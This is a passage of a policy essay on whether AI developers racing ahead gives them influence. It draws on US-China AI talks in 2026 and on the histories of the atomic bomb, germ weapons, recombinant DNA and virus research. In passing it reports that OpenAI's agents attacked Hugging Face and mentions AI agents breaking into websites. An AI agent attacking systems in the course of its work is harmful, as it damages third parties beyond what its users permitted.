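Only a rule that binds all the American companies would let the country use its lead. Amodei's proposal that governments and industry control the pace together fits this reasoning better than a plan just to get further ahead. A modest rule might cause little delay. Even if each new model doubled researchers' speed, his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using it in capabilities research would set that research back by at most about six weeks.

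A longer slowdown would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides kept it. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, so neither government is likely to accept a promise alone. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if the two countries can't agree on limits, since whoever builds superintelligence first would then know more about aligning it.

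### Talks with Beijing

American companies were ahead when the two governments began to talk in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Trump prefers the word "superintelligence".

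Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

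On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. According to KJZZ, the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

If American strength had won these talks, China should have conceded something, such as inspections of its data centres in return for chips. None of the announced terms requires more of China than of the United States. The two leaders' positions don't fit that explanation either. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that in September Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Two months later Trump, the leader of the stronger side, had changed his position.

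Shared fear better explains the subjects and the timing. In May, after Mythos had drawn attention to AI's skill at hacking, Bessent said he wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors". The incident channel followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both countries face that danger regardless of which has the better models.

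Being near the frontier still affects which countries are included in talks. Bessent called the United States and China the world's "two AI superpowers", and neither has much reason to negotiate such a channel with a country that has no advanced AI. But China is included even though it is in second place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. A bigger American lead might make China readier to compromise, as Aschenbrenner hoped, or more afraid of how the United States would use that lead. McGuire thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

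Safety-motivated developers may have contributed by making the danger visible. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it gave both governments a concrete example of a model too risky to release. There is less evidence that such developers shaped the terms. The technology executive who attended the May and September summits was Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who wanted to sell chips to China. He did not get everything he wanted, since the Commerce Department tightened the controls in November.

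Triolo said the incident channel will work only if both governments first make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share. Congress has not passed such a requirement. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for a warning about an attack in progress.

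## What the builders of the atomic bomb could influence

Before AI, the fear that a hostile state would build a dangerous technology first drew many scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of them later tried to influence what the government did with the bombs. Their record is the fullest test of whether building a dangerous technology gives its builders a say in how others use it.

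### Szilard's warning

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and at first tried to keep it from the Nazis. He assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty, which kept the patent secret. In early 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish measurements suggesting that a chain reaction would work. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published his anyway, and that spring German physicists alerted their government.

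Szilard then turned to the American government. He had no access to President Roosevelt, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to the president, as Physics World's *Leo Szilard* describes. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb and asked for official support for uranium research. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for the first year. He approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible.

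People who worry about AI sometimes cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, introduces a 72-page study by Katja Grace that checks whether this story is true. For the study, Grace interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, and asked how Szilard expected his patent to help, since patents usually make an idea more public (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

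Szilard clearly foresaw the risk, but it is harder to show that he reduced it. The secrecy he wanted among physicists broke down within months, and Germany's project failed mainly for other reasons. It is also doubtful that Einstein's letter caused the rush to build the bomb, which came two years later and followed a British report. In any case, Szilard was then asking the government to move faster, so his later requests for restraint are a better test of his influence.

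### The missing German bomb

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that the Germans could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943 if they knew what the Americans knew. He had no intelligence about German work, and he was arguing for more effort on his own programme. That month, Germany's leaders decided against a large atomic bomb programme. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* gives the historian Mark Walker's explanation that German officials and scientists did not think anyone could develop the weapon in time for a war they expected to win quickly.

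By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that America "had been" in a serious race with Germany, which suggests he already thought it was over. In November, Allied investigators captured German papers in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors.

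Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had joined to stop Hitler from getting it first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the project continued without him.

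Nearly everyone else stayed. The reason Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He wrote this forty years later, and it is only one man's impression. But if people had worked on the bomb only because they feared Germany, more of them would have left when that fear ended.

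In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) argues that good and very clever people working on the bomb were wrongly convinced that they were in a race, and that the main effect of their work was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. At its peak the project cost 0.4% of American GDP a year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Belfield thinks the chances of controlling the bomb internationally might have been much better if it had arrived after Stalin died in March 1953.

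The figure of a decade is a guess. The Soviet Union began its own programme during the war, though information stolen from the Manhattan Project greatly helped it. A commenter on Belfield's essay suspects him of judging the scientists with hindsight. In 1942 they could not rule out that a murderous regime would get the bomb first, and the commenter thinks they were right to act on that possibility. Belfield agrees that their decision was arguably right given what they knew.

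This defence covers joining the project in 1942 but not staying after the end of 1944. Scientists who joined because of the German threat needed to check whether it still existed, and to be willing to stop if it didn't. The same goes for AI developers who justify their work by the threat from a particular rival.

### The advisers and the dissenters

By the spring of 1945 the government was planning to use the bomb on Japan. Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and senior scientific administrators, to advise on it. Four of the bomb's builders served on the committee's scientific panel: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. No other scientists working on the bomb had comparable access to the people making the decision.

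On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. It had considered a demonstration. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the objections were that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or put American prisoners in the area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of a surprise attack.

The physicist James Franck and several colleagues, including Szilard, formed their own committee on the bomb's use only after Compton reported the committee's view to the Chicago laboratory, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days after the official recommendation, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, asked for a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They argued that if America secretly prepared such a weapon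 and suddenly used it on a city, other countries would not trust American promises to help abolish the weapon.

The Chicago group expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They thought neither secrecy nor control of uranium could protect America for longer than a few years. If international control looked unlikely, they advised against even a demonstration, because proof that the bomb worked would start the arms race sooner. Delaying the race would give America time to increase its lead.

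Their forecast was very good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans bombed Hiroshima. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, writes that officials and scientists had by then agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Franck could give the report only to one of Stimson's assistants. According to the Nuclear Museum, Compton attached a note criticising the report for not mentioning the lives that using the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, later remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

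The official panel, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed about a demonstration but wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on 21 June.

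The panel may have had some influence on the smaller question of whether to tell other countries about the bomb before using it. It advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China. On 6 June Stimson and President Truman had agreed that Truman would stall if anyone raised the subject at his coming meeting with Stalin. But OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, reports that on 21 June the committee wanted Truman to mention a new kind of weapon at the meeting. On 24 July Truman told Stalin that America had a weapon of unusual destructive force, but he didn't call it atomic or invite the cooperation that the panel had hoped for.

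On the main question, the scientists with access supported a decision the committee had already made, and the scientists who opposed it had no access. We therefore can't tell from June 1945 whether trusted builders could have stopped the bombing if they had tried. Ralph Bard, the navy's representative on the Interim Committee, wrote on 27 June that America should warn Japan, but the plan did not change.

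### The petition that never reached Truman

Szilard kept trying to reach the president. That spring he had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it on, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In July Szilard wrote a petition. The version in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it.

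Szilard softened the demand to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard argued that America's lead brought "the obligation of restraint". He and 69 others signed this version on 17 July, the day after the first successful test.

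Many people signed the petition at Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, before the army stopped its circulation. The petition failed at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a physicist there whom Szilard had asked to collect signatures, later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Belfield blames Byrnes for stopping the petition, but seems to confuse it with the memorandum Byrnes had refused earlier.

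The petition might have failed even if Truman had read it. The Allies published their surrender terms on 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have said he had met Szilard's main condition, though the terms mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the future of the emperor. The dissenters could not claim to speak for all the builders. In a July poll of 150 Chicago scientists, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Another 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily.

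Opposing the bomb's use was also risky. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* records that, while Szilard was gathering signatures for his petition, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for material to use against him. Groves found nothing, and Szilard escaped punishment. The Nuclear Museum reports that few of the other signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others refused the work on moral grounds. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the original, found that the same government file contained lists sorting the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". He concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

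### Civilian control

The scientists had their greatest success after the bombings, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 Congress received the May–Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have let military officers help run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it at first, but younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it. They formed associations, joined them into a national federation and went to Washington to lobby.

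This time the scientists had plenty of access to the press and Congress. Newspapers wanted to interview them, and members of Congress needed somebody to explain the bomb. Szilard testified against the War Department's bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that put civilians in charge, and the physicist Edward Condon advised his committee. Truman came to support McMahon's bill and signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which handed the army's atomic plants to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

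The scientists' campaign is good evidence that building a technology gives people influence, because worried academics who had never worked on the bomb would hardly have had such a hearing. But the campaigners didn't need to keep building the bomb to have this influence. Many had left the project or were about to return to their universities. They succeeded by working with allies in Congress and the public against a bill that their most famous colleagues had supported.

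The law gave the campaigners only part of what they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee. The final Act also kept severe secrecy rules, with the death penalty for the worst offences. The American stockpile still grew under civilian control, from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

The builders' other main aim was international control, and Oppenheimer had the access to pursue it that Szilard had lacked. In early 1946 he was the main scientific author of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants. Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added penalties for violators that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Belfield attributes the failure of the early proposals to both American lack of interest and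 Stalin's distrust. A well-placed adviser could get a proposal into negotiations but could not make either government want an agreement.

### The hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act also created the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers with a legal right to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired it. In October 1949, two months after the Soviet test, the committee considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan.

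All eight members present opposed the programme. Nobody yet had a workable design, and some members wanted to build a larger number of ordinary atomic bombs instead, but the members also had moral objections. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that America should never produce such a weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join America in pledging not to develop it.

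The Atomic Energy Commission sided with the scientists by three votes to two. Lewis Strauss, one of the two in the minority, wanted the hydrogen bomb, as did the military chiefs and Senator McMahon, who had won civilian control for the scientists three years earlier. Teller and Lawrence also campaigned for it, so its political supporters had distinguished builders of the atomic bomb on their side too. The final meeting, on 31 January 1950, lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, his advisers said they could, and he ordered the work to continue.

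This is the clearest nuclear test of whether insiders can change a government's decision. The advisers had legal standing, fame and a majority of the commission behind them, and this time they opposed what the government wanted. They lost to the argument that somebody else would build the weapon. Most of them continued to take part after Truman overruled them, including, as Belfield notes, Oppenheimer and Fermi. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later opposed nuclear weapons, thought his own father, a factory designer, was the only person who quit the programme over the decision.

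Truman's advisers were right that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. A Soviet group had been working on one since 1948. America tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb the next August and a true two-stage one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, later wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin's government, and that it would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Fermi and Rabi's pledge might therefore have failed, though America would have lost little by proposing it first.

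The government later used Oppenheimer's advice as evidence against him. In December 1953 it suspended his security clearance, partly because of old associations with communists and partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commission, with Strauss now its chairman, agreed, four to one, in June 1954. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Department annulled that decision because the process had been unfair.

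Oppenheimer lost his security clearance partly because of his advice against the hydrogen bomb, and partly because of his personal history and his lies to security officers. The government could end his influence by taking away his access to secrets, and other scientists saw that opposing a weapon could become part of a security case.

### Races against an imagined lead

A few years later, American experts again thought a dangerous rival was ahead. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report, which an expert panel wrote for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". If the Soviets had enough missiles, they could destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation.

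Ellsberg worked on this danger at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force. According to Belfield, who relies on Ellsberg's memoir, the air force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks and did not join RAND's generous pension scheme, because he doubted he would live to collect it. He wrote that he and his colleagues believed they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world".

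In 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviets had four ICBMs at one site, while the Americans had about forty. A now-declassified intelligence estimate from that September gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Both figures were far below earlier forecasts. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted about producing missiles "like sausages", but he had not made the effort needed to threaten a disarming attack. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets had given up their only opportunity to gain such an advantage, which contradicted the belief that they were bent on world conquest.

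Belfield thinks the mistaken fear brought forward America's build-up of ICBMs by about five years. Secrecy helped the mistake persist. Critics in the army and navy disputed the air force's forecasts but had little influence. The government classified the corrected estimate above top secret. Ellsberg had access to officials by then, and he helped shape a speech in October 1961 in which the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, hinted that America was far ahead. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 America had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

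Some of the scientists' critics might conclude that experts always exaggerate their rivals. The record is more mixed:

| Subject | American fear or forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Compton feared attacks in 1943 | Germany never tried to produce one on a large scale |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1953 at the earliest, by the official consensus | First test in August 1949 |
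| Soviet long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | About 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956, and 93 ever built |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Truman's advisers thought the Soviets could build one | They were already working on it |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1960–61 | Several hundred | Four, by Ellsberg's account |

A commenter similarly objected that Belfield's essay concentrates on two cases that support its conclusion. Belfield replied that he was not claiming mistaken races are the most common kind. He wanted people to remember these examples when they feel they must race, and to check the evidence first.

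The result of that check depends on which AI race is meant. Anthropic can see that OpenAI and Google are building frontier models, because both companies sell them. Nobody in 1942 had evidence that good about Germany. It is much less certain that China's government is racing to build superintelligence, and an American crash programme justified by the fear that it is could repeat the mistake of the missile gap.

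### What carries over to AI companies

The scientists of 1945 worked for the state in wartime, and the army owned what they built. Oppenheimer's panel told Stimson that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy. AI companies own their models, so Anthropic and OpenAI did not need a president's permission to hold back Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can also publish its reasons for holding back a model, while Rotblat could not even tell his colleagues why he was leaving the bomb project. Szilard's failure to influence the bombing of Japan is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer can control its own product.

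The history of the atomic bomb is better evidence about what happens once a government wants the technology for its own purposes. When Anthropic refused the defence department's terms, for example, the department could turn to other developers. If the US government took over frontier AI development, as it might in a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the companies' leaders could become advisers in roughly the position Oppenheimer held. They would then have to persuade officials who could ignore them or withdraw their access.

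Ownership also gives a company's leaders more power than its researchers. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade executives who may already have decided to release it, much as Franck's group wrote its report after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation. But today's engineers have better ways to apply pressure. They can go to the press or to a competitor, whereas nobody at Los Alamos could have taken the work to another American laboratory. In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to leave for Microsoft.

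The reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying don't depend on who owns the technology. AI researchers can be just as curious about whether the next model will work and just as worried about their careers. Many also hold shares whose value depends on their company's growth, a reason to continue that the scientists at Los Alamos did not have.

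## Restraint and evasion in biology

Nearly all the builders of the atomic bomb kept working after their original reason for building it no longer applied. In biology, by contrast, governments and scientists have stopped dangerous work several times, and in one recent case they tried to stop it before anyone had seriously begun.

### America gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Time's *Defense* reported that week that the Pentagon had argued the country had to match the Soviet Union. Nixon allowed only defensive research, such as work on vaccines, and the government destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

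Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had never made a weapon, helped bring this about. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls touring Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, as a government consultant in 1963. A colonel showed him where the army made anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought that was the best reason not to have them, because few countries could afford nuclear weapons and America had nothing to gain from introducing a cheap substitute.

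Meselson had no direct access to Nixon, but he had made friends with Henry Kissinger over lunches at Harvard, and he wrote papers for Kissinger after Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser. When the government had to decide whether the ban covered toxins, which both organisms and chemists can make, the military chiefs wanted to keep them and Kissinger proposed a compromise. Meselson argued for banning them all, and Nixon agreed. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only part of his paper that had mattered to Nixon was a passage on the president's credibility, which drew on a newspaper editorial.

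That is Meselson's own account, and many others were pushing in the same direction. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the defence secretary asked for a review because he expected public criticism, and that a panel of the president's science advisers also wanted to end the programme. Meselson also asked for much less than Szilard had in 1945. America already had nuclear weapons, and he argued in his studies that germ weapons added little to them.

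### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Nixon's decision also committed America to the aims of a British draft treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the draft until 1971, and both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Britain deserves much of the credit, but the treaty would have been harder to negotiate if America had still been making the weapons.

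The Convention did not provide for routine inspections. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and its reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments learned much more about the programme when the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev still denied that it existed, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

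People who think a careful developer must stay in the race can fairly cite this history. America stopped developing biological weapons, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then broke it for twenty years. But the Soviet programme dated from 1928, so American restraint did not create it, and more American weapons might have made it larger. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists distrust of Nixon's announcement among the reasons the programme expanded. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. When Soviet officials toured former American facilities in August 1972, their health minister complained that the visit was superficial.

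American agencies had encouraged this distrust. Until mid-1971 they used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, and the CIA kept a small stock of germs and toxins against Nixon's order. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the false reports did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. But *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that he and Zilinskas thought the Soviets may have greatly expanded their work on anthrax because they mistakenly believed in American production. A country or company that stops alone therefore has to convince its rivals that it has stopped.

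Soviet scientists also had influence, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov used his to enlarge the weapons programme. He wanted to bring genetic engineering to Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's. He persuaded the head of the programme that the technology would produce better weapons, a tactic Zilinskas calls playing "the military card".

The Soviet cheating did America little direct harm. Leitenberg found no Soviet system that could have delivered germs to the contiguous United States, and America could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. This is the weakest part of the comparison for anyone who wants an AI developer to stop alone, because a country without advanced AI may have no other way to deter a rival if the technology becomes as powerful as its builders expect.

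Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Convention, but the Bush administration rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect confidential business information. Meselson says the drug industry's association had assumed that inspections would be bad for business. But when he asked the head of Merck, a large drug company, he was told, "We would welcome verification!" Merck's valuable secrets were in its research laboratories, but inspectors would have visited its factories. AI companies have a stronger objection, because inspectors checking a limit on AI research would have to look at the research itself.

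### Scientists pause their own work

Genetic engineering was new when Ovchinnikov presented it to the generals. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford joined the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from a common gut bacterium, and some of his colleagues worried about what such hybrids might do if they escaped.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. The following February, about 150 scientists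 and some lawyers and reporters met at Asilomar in California. The scientists graded experiments by risk, kept the riskiest off limits, and agreed that the rest could resume with suitable containment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argues that the public trusted the scientists because the people with the most to gain from continuing had raised the alarm themselves. This supports the claim that builders have special authority when they warn about their own technology. But Berg's group gained that authority by stopping. The fears also turned out to be unfounded, since researchers have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. During the pause, the scientists lost some months of work on a small part of their field.

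Berg counts it as a success that Congress passed no restrictive law, but his critics think preventing one was the purpose of Asilomar. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists limited the discussion to the risks they knew best, chiefly accidental escapes from laboratories, and expected everyone else to defer to them. They left ethics and biological warfare off the agenda, and nobody from the developing world took part. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The critics see the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public reopening questions that the scientists had closed at Asilomar.

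Some participants partly agreed. An organiser brought many of the leaders back after 25 years, and in an account republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, he reports a consensus that the meeting had worked only because it was limited to safety. A broader meeting might have been fairer but failed to reach any agreement.

The omission of biological warfare looks worse now, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a programme to use the same methods in weapons. Nobody at Asilomar could have known whether that programme's laboratories were observing the moratorium, so the claim that it was "universally observed" can only apply to scientists who worked in the open.

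AI developers have also written rules for themselves, such as frontier safety policies, which California's legislature later adopted in part. Kennedy's complaint applies to those policies too. But unlike the scientists of 1974, who stopped work before writing their rules, most AI companies wrote theirs while training their next model.

### Making viruses more dangerous to study them

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

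Supporters argued that scientists had to make such a virus to defend against it. Health officials could then look for the same mutations in wild birds and prepare vaccines early. Critics replied that a natural virus might become contagious through different mutations, and that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The research case for building frontier AI is similar, and so is the main objection to it.

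Flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year, but the two sides came no closer to agreeing on the size of the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in billions of years. He wanted to do the experiments, which doesn't make his figure wrong but is a good reason to want outside assessors.

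That October, after accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, though it later exempted some projects. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review, under which officials could fund such work only if no safer method would bring the same benefit. The reviewers then received only a handful of projects.

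The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. He cut off federal money for dangerous experiments in China and some other countries, and suspended it at home until new rules were ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write them and missed the deadline, leaving the United States without a settled rule fourteen years after the ferret experiments.

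The 2014 pause partly worked because most of these laboratories depended on government grants. It did not bind foreign or privately funded researchers, and frontier AI companies don't need grants. Officials also struggled to define the experiments they wanted to stop, since ordinary vaccine work can involve changing a virus. Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar weakness because it exempts safety research.

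### A warning before the race

Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made from the mirror images of these molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

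Some of the 38 could have done the work themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to build a mirror cell but gave up after studying the danger. She was among roughly 300 people at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, according to Michigan Public (2025). *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that participants discussed whether to ban mirror life or ensure responsible use of the research, and who should decide. The meeting led to 27 published appeals on governing biotechnology but no binding rule.

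"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take large investments to build. That made the request not to build them easy to accept, since nobody had a product to withdraw or a competitor about to finish first. It also means the agreement is still untested. A better test will come when a mirror cell is nearly within reach and some laboratory thinks it has a good reason to make one.

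### Where AI falls

| Case | Who stopped | Rivals | Could others see cheating? | Money at stake | Who had influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The US government, alone | One main rival | Barely | Military budgets | Officials and outside scientists |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The researchers, together | Many laboratories | In open laboratories, but not in secret ones | Little at the time | The researchers |
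| Dangerous virus research, 2012 and 2014 | Flu researchers, then the US government as funder | A small field in several countries | Partly, through grants and publications | Research grants | Researchers, their critics and funders |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists who could have pursued it | None known to be close | Probably, while it needs a large effort | Very little | Those scientists |

AI companies have paused alone and for weeks at a time, more like the flu researchers' initial 60-day pause than Nixon's permanent decision. A handful of American companies and a few Chinese ones build models at or near the frontier, far fewer than the laboratories that observed the moratorium of 1974, so the number of rivals is less of an obstacle than it may seem.

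Cheating on an AI pause would in one respect be easier to spot than cheating on a germ weapons ban. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, while a weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant. But outsiders can't tell from the electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. A pause would therefore need inspectors inside the companies, and the Biological Weapons Convention never had inspectors for laboratories.

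In the pauses of 1974 and 2024, people who could do the work asked others to stop, and their expertise made the request persuasive. They did not have to stay ahead of anyone, and Meselson had no weapons programme. These cases suggest that governments and colleagues listen to experts, but they offer little evidence that experts must stay in the race to be heard.

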